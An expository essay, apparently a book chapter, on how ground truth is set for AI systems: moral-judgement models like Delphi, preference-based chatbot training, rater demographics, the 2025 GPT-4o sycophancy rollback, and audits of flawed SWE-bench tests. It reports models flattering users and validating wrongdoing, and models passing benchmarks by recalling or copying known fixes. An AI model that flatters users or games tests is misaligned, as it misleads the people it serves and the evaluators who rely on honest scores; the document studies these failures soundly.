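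The distinction between predicting moral opinions and prescribing behaviour is sound in principle. "Most of these workers would call this rude" is a prediction, and a pollster who publishes it hasn't told anyone how to behave. Talat and colleagues go too far if they mean that every model of moral opinion is prescriptive. But Delphi printed "It's rude" without indicating whose opinion that was. The wording matters, as it did for the annotators who judged a rule instead of a fact.

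The distinction becomes harder to maintain once another program acts on the output. Jiang and colleagues connected Delphi to a story generator. For each new sentence the generator proposed five candidates, Delphi scored them, and the system generally kept the one with the best moral score. Other researchers have used Delphi to steer characters in text games away from harmful actions. The reasoning behind such a system has three parts:

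- These workers would probably call the action wrong.
- The system should avoid what these workers would call wrong.
- So the system should avoid the action.

Delphi supplies only the first line, which is a description. The developer who connects the two programs adds the second, which is a prescription. That prescription may be quite reasonable for children's stories and much less so for a medical adviser, but the developer has to defend it, and Delphi's accuracy does not help justify it.

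The repairs to Delphi are also hard to reconcile with the claim that it only describes people's opinions. When its answers conflicted with the Declaration of Human Rights, the team counted this as bias and gathered new data to reduce it. A model of opinion would be wrong only if it misreported what the workers think, even if they think homeless people have fewer rights. The team was right to want a better answer, but its moral standard didn't come from the survey.

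### Rawls and the judgement of the crowd

Jiang and colleagues are open about this, and they defend their general approach with the work of the philosopher John Rawls. In 1951 Rawls proposed a procedure for ethics that starts from cases instead of principles, by gathering people's judgements about many particular situations and then looking for the patterns behind them. Jiang and colleagues see Delphi as this procedure at a scale that was impossible in 1951. They argue that it handles cases such as lying to protect someone's feelings better than fixed rules do, and that it leaves less room for the researchers' own values.

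Delphi follows the outline of the procedure but leaves out some of its main conditions. Rawls asked for the considered judgements of competent people, who know the relevant facts, have thought about the case and stand to gain nothing from the answer. Workers who write rules of thumb about a stranger's quarrel may or may not meet that description, and the Norm Bank doesn't show whether they do. Rawls also wanted the judgements to lead to principles that people could state and examine, whereas Delphi uses a network with 11 billion adjustable numbers to produce more judgements.

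By 1971 Rawls had concluded that ethics must "work from both ends". People should revise their principles when these clash with firm judgements about cases, but they should also give up judgements, even popular ones, that conflict with principles of justice. He called the result reflective equilibrium. Averaging survey answers can't produce it, because counting how many people hold a judgement doesn't show whether they should give it up.

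Jiang and colleagues accept that Delphi covers only one end, and they built a hybrid to show what the other might look like. For a question such as whether to kill a bear to save a child, the hybrid works in four steps:

1. It rephrases the question and splits it into parts, such as "killing a bear" and "saving your child".
2. It collects Delphi's verdict on each version and part.
3. It adds verdicts from ten general rules, such as "do not kill", taken from the philosopher Bernard Gert.
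4. It marks which verdicts contradict each other and searches for the final answer that fits the whole set best.

The hybrid did 3.7% better than Delphi on morally extreme questions from the public and 2.0% worse on the Norm Bank. The lower Norm Bank score may not be a fault, since a system that corrects popular mistakes should sometimes disagree with the crowd. An engineer can also see which rule or verdict led to an answer. The hybrid still falls short of what Rawls described, because its ten rules are fixed in advance and are not revised in response to the cases.

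### Grading the reasoning instead of the verdict

Newer benchmarks try to avoid declaring one verdict correct. *MoReBench* (2025) presents 1,000 moral scenarios and scores the reasoning a model writes out, so two models can reach opposite conclusions and both score well. Experts supplied more than 23,000 criteria, about 23 per scenario, for what good reasoning should include or avoid, such as naming a relevant consideration, weighing a trade-off or giving advice someone could act on.

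This is an improvement, because people who disagree about a verdict can often agree on what anyone deciding should consider. But LaCroix and Luccioni's argument still applies, because the criteria are also labels, written by experts instead of the workers. Whether an answer must mention the interests of animals or the will of God is a moral question. *MoReBench* also reports that models favour certain theories, including Jeremy Bentham's utilitarianism and Immanuel Kant's ethics of duty. Calling that a fault requires a view of what the right mixture of theories would be.

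The scores also depend on how researchers prompt the models. *MoReBench* found that success in mathematics, coding and science doesn't predict success in moral reasoning, and its results have contributed to a view that models are bad at moral reasoning. *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* (2026) disputes that view. It reports that models have substantial moral knowledge and that, with better prompting, even some smaller models do well on the four abilities it tests. It also calls the labels in ETHICS "putative" ground truth, a qualification the original ETHICS paper doesn't make.

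*Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* lists two other kinds of test that come closer to avoiding the argument because they rely on weaker claims. One kind compares the range of values that models express with the range found among people. This comparison is descriptive, so it needs no correct verdict. The other kind tests reasoning within one moral theory. There is often a definite answer to what a utilitarian should say about a case, and an emotivist can accept that answer without believing that utilitarianism is true. But a developer who wants a system to act on such answers must still decide whether to follow utilitarianism.

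## Chatbot training: human preferences as the measure of a good answer

The workers behind Delphi judged whether actions were right or wrong. The people who help train chatbots usually have the simpler task of reading two answers to the same request and picking the better one. This works even for requests with no single correct answer, such as a request for a letter of condolence, because people can often say which of two letters they prefer even if they can't define a good letter. The ground truth is then a record of the trainers' choices, and a good answer is one they would have chosen.

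### From choices to a reward

Developers call the method reinforcement learning from human feedback. OpenAI used it to turn GPT-3, which merely continued texts, into InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT that followed instructions. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, describe three steps:

1. People write good answers to sample requests, and the model learns to imitate them.
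2. The model produces several answers to each new request, and people rank them. The developers then train a second program, the reward model, to give every answer a number, with higher numbers for the answers people preferred.
3. The chatbot answers more requests, the reward model scores the answers, and the training software makes high-scoring answers more likely. No person needs to read them.

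Step 2 needs a rule that links choices to numbers. The usual one is the Bradley-Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952. If answers A and B have rewards *r*A and *r*B, then

P(A preferred to B) = 1/(1 + exp(−(*r*A − *r*B)))

Equal rewards give a probability of 50%. Rearranging the formula gives the reward gap that matches a known split of preferences: *r*A − *r*B = ln(P/(1 − P)). If 75 of 100 people prefer A, the gap is ln(0.75/0.25) = ln 3, or about 1.1.

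The reward model learns this gap by reducing the same logarithmic loss as the spam filter. The table shows the total loss for all 100 choices.

| Reward gap | Predicted share for A | Total loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 69.3 |
| 1.1 | 75% | 56.2 |
| 2.2 | 90% | 65.5 |

The predictions depend only on the difference between the two rewards. Adding 5 to both changes none of the predictions, so a gap of 1.1 can separate two useless answers or two excellent ones.

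### What one number leaves out

*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a user who writes "I'm struggling with a loss". One answer offers the comfort of faith, and the other says that healing takes time. Suppose 75 of 100 people choose the secular answer. The reward model learns a gap of 1.1 between the two answers' scores but nothing about the other 25 people. They may have been religious or recently bereaved, or may have clicked without reading. They may have slightly preferred their answer or found the other one hurtful. These cases call for different behaviour from the chatbot but all produce the same gap. The reward model can distinguish between users only by what they write in the request.

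Step 3 then enlarges the majority, because it pushes the chatbot towards the highest reward instead of training it to give each answer as often as people chose it. Developers limit this with a penalty for moving away from the model that came out of step 1, and a number called β sets the penalty's strength. A fully trained chatbot's odds of giving A instead of B are the original odds multiplied by exp((*r*A − *r*B)/β), which here is 3 to the power 1/β. If β were 1 and both answers had been equally likely at first, the chatbot would give the secular answer 75% of the time. Ouyang and colleagues set β to 0.02, which makes the multiplier 3⁵⁰, a number with 24 digits. Real training stops well short of that, but the answer the 25 people chose could still almost disappear.

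Some patterns of preference can't be represented by a single number per answer. Suppose three equally large groups rank three answers, from best to worst, as A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B. Two-thirds of people then prefer A to B, two-thirds prefer B to C, and two-thirds prefer C to A. The Bradley-Terry model fits these preferences best when all three answers have the same reward, so it predicts an even split for each pair.

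### InstructGPT's forty contractors

OpenAI hired about 40 contractors to write and rank answers for InstructGPT. It chose them partly by how often they agreed with its researchers when ranking answers and flagging sensitive text, with a rough cut-off of 75%. Even so, the contractors agreed with each other on only 72.6% of comparisons. A second group, hired without this screening, agreed slightly more often, at 77.3%.

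This disagreement limits how accurate a reward model can be. A model that always gave the higher score to the answer most contractors preferred would match an individual contractor's choice between 73% of the time, if the disagreement was concentrated in a few comparisons, and 84%, if it was spread evenly. The reward models that Ouyang and colleagues tested matched 72.4% of choices by contractors whose choices they were trained on and 69.6% of choices by other contractors. To save money, OpenAI had only one contractor label most comparisons, so nobody can tell which of those labels other contractors would have disputed.

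The contractors' instructions also shaped the answers. During training, contractors had to put helpfulness first, but in the final evaluation they had to put truthfulness and harmlessness first, which the researchers said was "what we really care about". The researchers postponed the harder question of when a chatbot should refuse a request, and InstructGPT usually did what users asked even when it could cause harm. The instructions also told contractors to reward answers that were humble about the limits of their knowledge. Ouyang and colleagues suspect that this is partly why InstructGPT hedged so much. When asked what happens if you fire a cannonball at a pumpkin, it replied that there was no way to predict this accurately.

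Nineteen contractors answered a survey about themselves. Of these, 22% were Filipino, 22% Bangladeshi and 17% American. About three-quarters were under 35, and nine in ten had a university degree. The paper states that the contractors were "clearly not representative of the full spectrum of people" who would use the models or be affected by them. It adds that the data also reflected the preferences of the researchers, who wrote the instructions and settled doubtful cases in a chat room, and of OpenAI's customers, who submitted most of the requests. Many of these customers had joined through a waiting list that began with OpenAI employees.

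InstructGPT succeeded by its own standard. The contractors preferred the answers of a version with 1.3 billion adjustable numbers to those of a GPT-3 model more than 100 times larger, and contractors who had supplied no training data had similar preferences. These results are good evidence that the method can satisfy people like those who did the ranking, but they don't establish how well it satisfies anyone else.

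### Who chose, and from what

Newer datasets make that question easier to study because they link each choice to the person who made it. The table is based on a comparison by Zhang and colleagues. HH is an early dataset on helpfulness and harmlessness from the AI company Anthropic.

| Dataset | Comparisons | Annotators | Not in English | Choices linked to individuals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH | 169,352 | 115 | 0% | no |
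| PRISM | 27,172 | 1,500 | 1% | yes |
| Community Alignment | 233,319 | 3,603 | 66% | yes |

Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) recruited people born in 75 countries for *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, asked them about their backgrounds and values, and had them talk to 21 models and rate the answers. The models' ranking depended on who rated them. One model fell seven places among participants from Asia, and another rose seven places among those from Africa. People also disagreed about answers to nearly identical questions, such as whether God exists, so the differences didn't come only from their choice of topics.

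Kirk and colleagues then simulated letting a small group choose one model for everybody. When 100 American men chose, the US population as a whole tended to get a model it liked less than when 100 representative people chose. A group of 100 white Americans chose slightly better for the population as a whole than a representative group did, but worse for people who weren't white, which the overall average hides. The most popular model was Americans' top choice 45% of the time. Kirk and colleagues stress that this is less than a majority, but it is a strong result because participants were choosing among up to four answers.

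Raters' age may matter more than the categories researchers usually worry about. For *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs*, Petrova, Gordon and Blindow (2026) had 23,404 people in the United States and Britain compare 28 models. A model's rank in an age group differed from its overall rank by 2.8 places on average, compared with 1.5 for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups. One model from the French company Mistral came first among Americans aged 18 to 34 and fifth among those over 55. Many of the lower-ranked models were too close to separate statistically, so some of these shifts reflect tiny differences in preference. People declared a tie 10% of the time when asked which model was better overall, but 65% of the time when asked about trust, ethics and safety. Comparisons may therefore be a poor way to train a chatbot on these qualities, since most people can't see a difference in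 a short conversation.

Other results suggest less division. *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (2026) collected about 23,000 judgements of how to act in everyday situations, ten per situation, and found that different demographic groups chose actions showing a given trait at similar rates. Most of the raters lived in the United States or Britain, and similar average rates can hide disagreement about particular situations, but the finding is a reason not to assume that every preference divides along demographic lines.

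Even carefully recruited raters can also choose only among the answers they are shown. Zhang and colleagues surveyed 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India, showing them answers that leaned towards secular or traditional values, or towards personal freedom or security. Preferences varied widely within every country. When 21 language models answered the same requests in English, nearly all their answers leaned towards secular values and personal freedom. Only 41% of the participants' scores fell in that region, though the scores measure values, so the other 59% didn't necessarily dislike the answers. Most sets of four answers from one model included none that leaned towards either traditional values or security.

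The researchers' remedy was to ask a single model to write four answers "that represent diverse values", which raised the share of sets with a traditional answer from 15% to 60%. They then tried to train models towards each kind of value. Models trained on ordinary sets of answers did little better than the originals, but those trained on the varied sets won roughly 70–90% of comparisons. An AI judge made the choices in place of human raters, so the experiment tested what models can learn from the answers on offer.

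Publishing individual choices doesn't by itself change what a chatbot learns, because someone still has to choose a rule for combining them, as with toxic comments. *HelpSteer2*, another preference dataset, at first gave only the average of five annotators' scores and later added the individual scores. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) describes this change and cites evidence that training on combined labels rewards a model for a decisive answer just as much when annotators were split as when they agreed.

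### GPT-4o and the thumbs-up button

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model that most people then used in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users and agreed with them far too readily, which researchers call sycophancy. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it was also "validating doubts, fueling anger, urging impulsive actions". On the night of 27 April, OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage, and on 28 April it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

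ChatGPT's training combined several rewards, such as those for being correct, being safe and following OpenAI's written principles. The update added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under each answer. This signal is useful because a thumbs-down often means something went wrong, but people also press thumbs-up because an answer pleased them. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the influence of the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy.

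An invented example shows how a change in weights can do this. Suppose a user asks for an opinion on a bad business plan.

| Answer | Main reward | User feedback | Total, weighted 80/20 | Total, weighted 50/50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frank | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.72 | 0.60 |
| Flattering | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.58 | 0.70 |

Neither answer has changed, and neither have the people rating them, but under the second weighting the training software will make flattery more likely.

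OpenAI had tested the update before releasing it. Its automatic evaluations looked good, but none measured sycophancy. The small number of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, and OpenAI had to decide whether their impressions should outweigh these results. It released the update and later called this the wrong decision.

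The trial with users was a weak check because it partly repeated the training signal. OpenAI judges such trials by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, users' preferences between answers, and how much people use the model. A chatbot that has learned to collect thumbs-up will do well on a test that counts them. As with the spam filter, the same people's habits supply both the target and the score. The testers had the advantage of judging by a different standard.

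OpenAI has since added tests for sycophancy and said that problems with a model's behaviour can now block a release even when user trials go well. It also promised to give more weight to testers' impressions and, in some cases, to let volunteers try a model first. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed the sycophancy on too much attention to short-term feedback and promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction. It also said that one default personality can't suit 500 million weekly users, and offered them more control over it.

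These accounts come from OpenAI, the company that made the mistake, and in the second it called its diagnosis an early assessment. OpenAI did not publish an experiment that removed only the thumbs-up reward, so nobody outside the company can say how much of the change that reward caused.

### How much people favour agreement

Experiments confirm that people like agreeable answers, at least about their own conduct. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) first tested 11 models on 2,000 stories from a Reddit forum whose readers had voted that the writer was in the wrong. On average, the models said the writer was not at fault in 51% of cases. The Decoder describes one case in which someone had hung their rubbish on a tree in a park without bins. The top human reply said visitors should take their rubbish home, while GPT-4o called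 the person's intention to clean up "commendable".

The team then ran two experiments with 1,604 people. In the first, participants read about a conflict, imagined being the person in the wrong, and saw either a flattering or a critical answer. In the second, they talked to a chatbot for eight rounds about a conflict from their own lives. In both, people who got the flattering version rated the quality of the answers 9% higher, trusted the model more and were more willing to use it again. They also felt more strongly that they had been right, and their willingness to apologise or make amends was 28% lower in the first experiment and 10% lower in the second. The version published in *Science* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) has three experiments and 2,405 participants.

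A quality rating is therefore a proxy label, and in these conversations it moved in the opposite direction from something people have reason to care about. The finding also casts doubt on whether using long-term satisfaction instead would solve the problem. If flattered users are more eager to return, measuring return visits could reward flattery too.

The bias is smaller in the datasets that developers train on. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) used an AI grader to measure how much each answer in three datasets agreed with the user. One dataset comes from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors vote for the better of two models' answers.

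| Dataset | Preferred answer more agreeable | Equally agreeable | Less agreeable | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | +10.6 points |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | +8.6 points |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | +1.5 points |

Much of this preference is harmless, because agreeing with a user who is right is a good answer. But when users made invalid claims about morality or their relationships, Chatbot Arena's voters still favoured the more agreeable answer, by 23.4 points, while Community Alignment's annotators slightly favoured the less agreeable one. The Arena result is consistent with the experiments by Cheng and colleagues, since Arena's voters are also real users judging replies to their own messages. The Community Alignment result suggests that a developer can reduce the problem by changing who judges the answers and what the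 judges see.

Even a weak preference in the labels can strongly affect a chatbot. In HH, excluding ties, people chose the more agreeable answer 59% of the time. If the answers didn't differ in any other way, the Bradley-Terry formula would give the more agreeable one a reward about 0.35 higher, and step 3 of the training would push the chatbot towards such answers. Bhattacharjee and colleagues examined the labels but didn't train a chatbot on them, so they didn't measure the size of this effect.

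They did test one of the remedies OpenAI had offered, adapting to different people, which many assistants now do by keeping a profile of each user. When the researchers placed a short matching profile directly before a question, 14 models agreed inappropriately 7 points more often on average. The increase ranged from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. Adapting to the 25 people whom a single default ignores can therefore lead a model to tell them what they want to hear.

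### Principles, rubrics and AI judges

Developers now supplement, or sometimes replace, human comparisons with written standards that a model applies. In Constitutional AI, which Anthropic introduced in 2022, a model criticises and rewrites its own answers according to a list of principles, then judges which of two answers follows the principles better. OpenAI publishes a *Model Spec* that describes how its models should behave, and considers whether they follow it, among other factors, when setting rewards. A rubric is a more specific list of what a good answer should contain or avoid, which a judge model uses to score answers. For some work, such as programming, developers can use automatic tests instead.

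With a judge model, people don't have to judge each answer during training. In one common method, the chatbot writes several answers to a request and the judge model scores each one. The software subtracts the group's average from each score and divides the result by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely the scores vary. Scores of 2, 4, 4 and 6 become about −1.4, 0, 0 and +1.4, so the software makes the chatbot more likely to give the last answer and less likely to give the first.

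People can read written standards and dispute them, but they can't argue with a hundred thousand clicks. They can check, for example, whether a document includes a rule against flattery. A written rule isn't enough, though. The *Model Spec* already discouraged sycophancy when OpenAI released the flattering GPT-4o, but the release process didn't include a test for it.

Rubrics can also reward the fault they should prevent. Bhattacharjee and colleagues asked the model Claude Opus to write rubrics for 20 appealing values, such as empathy, without mentioning sycophancy. The rubric for supportiveness rewarded answers that "validate their views", and the one for social harmony rewarded answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". For each value, the team then trained one small model on the rubric and another on a rubric that favoured the opposite.

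| Training steps | Extra inappropriate agreement from emphasising the value |
|---|---|
| 10 | 0.3 points |
| 250 | 1.1 points |
| 500 | 1.7 points |
| 1,000 | 3.0 points |

By the end, all 20 pairs differed in the same direction. The effect is modest, and the researchers had picked values that were likely to cause trouble. With 20 values picked at random, some rubrics increased sycophancy and others reduced it. A well-meant rubric can therefore teach flattery, and more training makes it worse, but the experiment didn't measure how often this happens in commercial chatbots.

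Human judgement still shapes this process, but fewer people exercise it. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) argues that AI feedback shifts important decisions away from the people who contribute data and towards the judge model and those who write its instructions. People still choose the principles, pick the judge and decide when its verdicts are good enough. The judge was usually trained on human preferences too, so earlier raters' choices may affect its verdicts in ways nobody can trace. The human part can be small. The grader that Bhattacharjee and colleagues used scored 41,783 items from the preference datasets, and the case for trusting it rests on 398 examples labelled by a handful of people, whose verdicts it matched about 92% of the time.

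### Errors in labels that models produce

AI judges look reliable when measured by consistency. *TaP* (2025), which describes a method for generating preference data automatically, reports that models agreed with each other on more than 90% of comparisons, while human annotators agreed with one another on about 80%. Models agreed with humans on roughly 80%, and on 90% in the best case.

These figures are less reassuring than they seem. If two models each independently differed from a human's choice 20% of the time, they would agree with each other at most 68% of the time. Agreement above 90% means they mostly differ from the human on the same comparisons. Either the human made a mistake that both models avoided, or the models share a bias, and we can't tell which from the agreement rates alone.

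Labels that a model attaches to its own writing need checking as well. To test for sycophancy, Bhattacharjee and colleagues generated 3,298 messages, each meant to use a particular tactic, such as flattery or emotional pressure. Two other models then examined 210 of the messages without seeing the labels. Both models found the intended tactic in 76% of the messages, but they agreed that it was the main one in only 23%. The researchers therefore treat the labels as a record of what they asked for, not of what each message does.

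The usual check misses a more damaging kind of error. *Who Is the Regression About?* (Farahat, 2026) used a small language model to label 35,618 LinkedIn job advertisements as remote or not. The model wrongly labelled fewer than 1% of the jobs that were not remote, and many of these apparent mistakes were errors in the employers' own records. Checking a sample of the jobs labelled "remote" would have shown that almost all of them were correct. But the model had missed 55% of the remote jobs. Of every 1,000 advertisements, about 130 were for remote jobs, and about 70 of those were labelled "not remote", so this check would not have covered them.

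The missed jobs also paid about 8% more than comparable ones the model caught. The model tended to catch a remote job when a short advertisement mentioned remote work at the top, and to miss it when a long one mentioned it once, and long advertisements were usually for better-paid jobs. As a result, the estimated pay difference between remote and other jobs was nearly 40% too low. Labelling more advertisements would have made the estimate look more certain without correcting it.

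Job advertisements are easier to check than chatbot answers, because a person can read one and tell whether the job is remote. A developer who uses a model to find flattering or dangerous answers can make the same mistake by reviewing only the answers it flags. Farahat recommends sampling both flagged and unflagged items, and hiding from the person labelling them the result that the labels will help to estimate. In a small test, human labels followed pay about three times as closely when the salaries were visible as when they were hidden. The difference was too uncertain to be conclusive, but it is a reason to check human labels too.

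## Coding benchmarks: hidden tests as the standard of a correct fix

Coding benchmarks judge a finished program by running it against a set of tests, which it either passes or fails, rather than by having people vote on the right answer. But people wrote those tests, often for another purpose, and decided what they would check. Audits published in 2026 found that many tests in the two best-known coding benchmarks fail correct work or pass incorrect work.

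### How SWE-bench grades a fix

SWE-bench, released in 2023, takes its tasks from the history of 12 open-source projects in the programming language Python. A user of one of these projects reports a fault in a short text called an issue. A developer repairs the fault and submits the new code, usually with new tests to show that the repair works. SWE-bench turns this history into a task:

1. An AI agent receives the issue and the project's code as it stood before the repair.
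2. The agent edits the code. Its set of edits is called a patch.
3. The benchmark software runs two groups of tests that the agent has never seen. One group failed before the human repair and passed after it, so it checks whether the fault is gone. The other group passed both before and after, so it checks that nothing else has broken.
4. The patch counts as correct only if it passes every test in both groups.

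The ground truth is whatever the tests check, not the human repair itself, so a patch can look quite different from the repair and still pass. However, *Spec-Test Coverage Gap* (Aggarwal and Hu, 2026) points out that developers wrote most of these tests to confirm one particular repair, not to accept every repair that works.

### From 1,699 tasks to 500

OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) gives an example of a flawed hidden test. The agent must fix an issue in scikit-learn, a machine-learning library, where a function ignores a setting called "copy". To pass the test, the function must issue a warning worded exactly as the developers agreed in a discussion the agent can't see.

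OpenAI had 93 developers review 1,699 SWE-bench tasks. Three of them rated each task from 0 to 3 for how vague the issue was and how unfair the tests were. A rating of 2 or 3 from any one reviewer removed the task, a much stricter rule than the majority votes behind most image and toxicity labels. Reviewers flagged 38.3% of tasks for vague issues and 61.1% for tests that might reject valid solutions. With other problems included, the review removed 68.3% of the tasks, which left about 540. OpenAI chose 500 of these for a new benchmark, SWE-bench Verified. GPT-4o's best score rose from 16% on the original benchmark to 33.2% on the new one. Part of the rise may have come from a larger share of easy tasks, but scores also went up among tasks of similar difficulty.

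Even a rule this strict misses some faults. If each reviewer independently overlooks a fault 40% of the time, all three overlook it 6.4% of the time. If 1,250 of the 1,699 tasks were faulty, about 80 of them would then go undetected.

### Tests that reject correct fixes

By early 2026 the best score on SWE-bench Verified was 80.9%, up only six points in six months. OpenAI wanted to know whether the remaining failures were the models' fault or the benchmark's. For OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), published on 23 February, at least six engineers reviewed each of 138 tasks that the company's o3 model had not consistently solved in 64 attempts. They found serious faults in 59.4% of them:

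- In 35.5% of the 138 tasks, the tests require details that the issue never states.
- In 18.8%, the tests check features that the issue never asks for.
- The other 5.1% have miscellaneous faults.

One unstated detail is the name of a function. Pylint, a tool for checking Python code, includes a program that draws diagrams of other programs. A user complained that the diagrams ignored type hints, the notes in which programmers state what kind of value a variable holds, and wanted to see "a : String" in the diagram. The developer who fixed this wrote a function called `get_annotation`, and the new tests load it by name. An agent that solved the problem with a function called `read_type_hint` would fail those tests.

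| | Human repair | Agent's repair |
|---|---|---|
| Diagram shows "a : String" | yes | yes |
| Name of the new function | `get_annotation` | `read_type_hint` |
| Test file loads | yes | no |
| Grade | correct | wrong |

The test file tries to import `get_annotation`, a name nobody had mentioned to the agent, and stops with an error on that line before checking any diagrams.

A task from SymPy, a mathematics library, shows how tests can cover unrequested features. A developer fixed three issues together and wrote tests for all three, but the benchmark gives models only one of the issues. Models often fixed that issue but failed the tests for the other two.

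Because OpenAI chose the 138 tasks for being hard, the 59.4% doesn't apply to all 500. But 59.4% of 138 is 82 tasks, so 16% of the benchmark would be flawed even if the other 362 tasks were all sound. If those 82 tasks were impossible, the highest legitimate score would be about 84%.

Earlier estimates were lower. Brand and Denain (2025), in *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?*, looked at 40 tasks that none of five leading systems had solved and judged 14 invalid. From this they estimated an error rate of 5–10% for the whole benchmark.

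Aggarwal and Hu got a higher figure, flagging 23% of SWE-bench Verified tasks as too strict. They had two AI models read each issue and its tests, and flagged a task if both models judged that some reasonable fix would fail. On tasks that earlier evidence had already classified, this method caught 89% of the strict ones and wrongly flagged 4% of the fair ones, though most of the classified tasks were clear cases.

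They then had a model loosen the disputed requirements and reran 2,186 patches that had failed the original tests, of which 61% now passed. Some of those patches are probably wrong, because looser tests accept more incorrect patches as well as more correct ones. When the researchers made the model loosen tests that neither judge had flagged, 29% of the failed patches passed. The 61% is best read as an upper limit, but the difference between the two figures is hard to explain unless many of the flagged tests are too strict.

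For *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), however, the research organisation METR asked maintainers of three of the projects to review some failed patches. The tests had rejected a valid fix in only 1 of 27 issues, though with so few issues the true rate could be as high as 19%. Maintainers also reject working code that is badly written, so they would accept fewer failed patches than a reviewer who checks only whether the fault is fixed.

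### Passing a test from memory

When a test requires a name that the task description doesn't mention, a model can still pass if it saw the original fix during training. Researchers call it contamination when a model's training data includes a benchmark's tasks or their solutions. Contamination is hard to avoid with SWE-bench because its projects are public and developers commonly train models on public code.

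OpenAI noticed the problem when its GPT-5.2 model solved 31 tasks that the company had judged almost impossible. One came from Django, a framework for building websites. The task's tests require an option called `edit_only`, which the issue doesn't explicitly ask for. The model wrote in its reasoning that Django might have added such an option around version 4.1, which was correct.

OpenAI then had GPT-5 question three other models about every task, for up to 15 turns each, to look for signs that they had memorized it. In one example, Gemini 3 Flash received only a task's identification code and produced details of the issue and the human-written fix, including line numbers. All three models could reproduce at least some of the fixes or issue texts. Because GPT-5 had access to the answers and might have revealed them, another model checked the strongest cases for leaks.

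Strict tests and contamination together can reverse the ranking a benchmark should give. A skilled programmer who has read only the pylint issue will probably fail, while a model that remembers the fix will pass. But passing doesn't prove that a model remembered the fix. Aggarwal and Hu note that an agent could also have guessed the missing detail or inferred it from the surrounding code. The 30 leading submissions they examined solved an average of 31% of the flagged tasks, compared with 88% of the others, and nobody has worked out how much of that 31% came from memory.

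### SWE-bench Pro

OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and recommended SWE-bench Pro, a newer benchmark from the data company Scale AI. Its public part has 731 tasks in several programming languages. The tasks require larger repairs than those in SWE-bench Verified, and people wrote a list of requirements for each one to fill gaps in the original issue.

The day after this recommendation, *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a post on the forum LessWrong, presented an audit of 100 random tasks and urged developers not to switch. Many of the tests barely checked the requested feature, and one required a wrong answer. That task involved an operator that should report whether a value is missing from a list. The number 3 is not among 5, 3.14159 and 4, so the operator should return "true", but the test expected "false", so an agent that followed the requirements would have failed.

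OpenAI reached a similar verdict five months later in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, published in July 2026. It notes that the best score on the 731 tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. An automatic filter picked out 286 suspicious tasks, which the company then examined in two ways. AI agents investigated each task by running its code, and a researcher made the final decision. This review found 200 broken tasks, or 27.4% of the benchmark. Separately, five engineers reviewed each task and found 249 broken, or 34.1%. Both figures may be too low, because neither review covered the tasks that the filter had missed. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation of the benchmark. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* describes one broken task, in which the instructions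 called for a single space and the hidden test expected two.

These figures imply that the best model passed many broken tasks. Its score of 80.3% means it passed 587 tasks, but the engineers counted only 482 as sound, so at least 105 of the passes were on tasks they considered broken. Some of those would have been easy to pass, because the engineers named weak tests as the main fault in about 69 tasks. The other passes, at least 36, were on tasks with different faults, such as requirements that the model had no fair way to infer. Guessing, memory or copying could explain some of them. The Decoder reports that Artificial Analysis, a firm that ranks AI models, had dropped SWE-bench Pro in June because some models copied the fix from the project's history.

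### Tests that accept wrong fixes

A hidden test can lower scores by being too strict and rejecting correct patches, or raise them by being too lenient and accepting wrong ones. *SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of a lenient test from Django, which has to pass a database password to another program. That program accepts only text, so the human fix converts the password to text first. The hidden test uses only a password that is already text, so twenty-five patches passed without the conversion, although they would break on a password stored as a number.

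To find more such gaps, Yu and colleagues had AI models write deliberately wrong patches that passed the existing tests, then write new tests to catch them. They applied the stronger tests to 11,041 previously accepted patches from 30 leading systems on SWE-bench Verified and rejected 19.8%. All 30 systems changed rank, and the top system fell to fifth as its score dropped from 78.8% to 62.2%. ImageNet's rankings changed much less when researchers corrected its labels, but the top five systems on SWE-bench Verified had been only 2.4 points apart, so a small correction could reorder them. *UTBoost* (2025), an earlier project, had found only 169 wrongly accepted patches in SWE-bench Verified.

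The added tests may be too strict themselves. Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *TestJack*, argue that tests modelled on the human repair can punish choices that the issue left open. Their own method starts from the wording of the task:

1. An AI model lists what the task asks for and looks for a requirement that the agent's patch may have missed.
2. It writes a test for that requirement, and keeps the test only if the human repair passes and the agent's patch fails.
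3. Another model checks that the task really did ask for the behaviour being tested.

By this standard, 7.6% of the passing patches on SWE-bench Verified were wrong, as were 29.2% on SWE-bench Pro and 43.5% on DeepSWE, whose tests were all written from scratch to avoid the weaknesses of borrowed ones. The 7.6% and the 19.8% aren't directly comparable, because they come from different agents' patches and the two teams used different rules for what an issue implies. Computation can't determine which rule is right.

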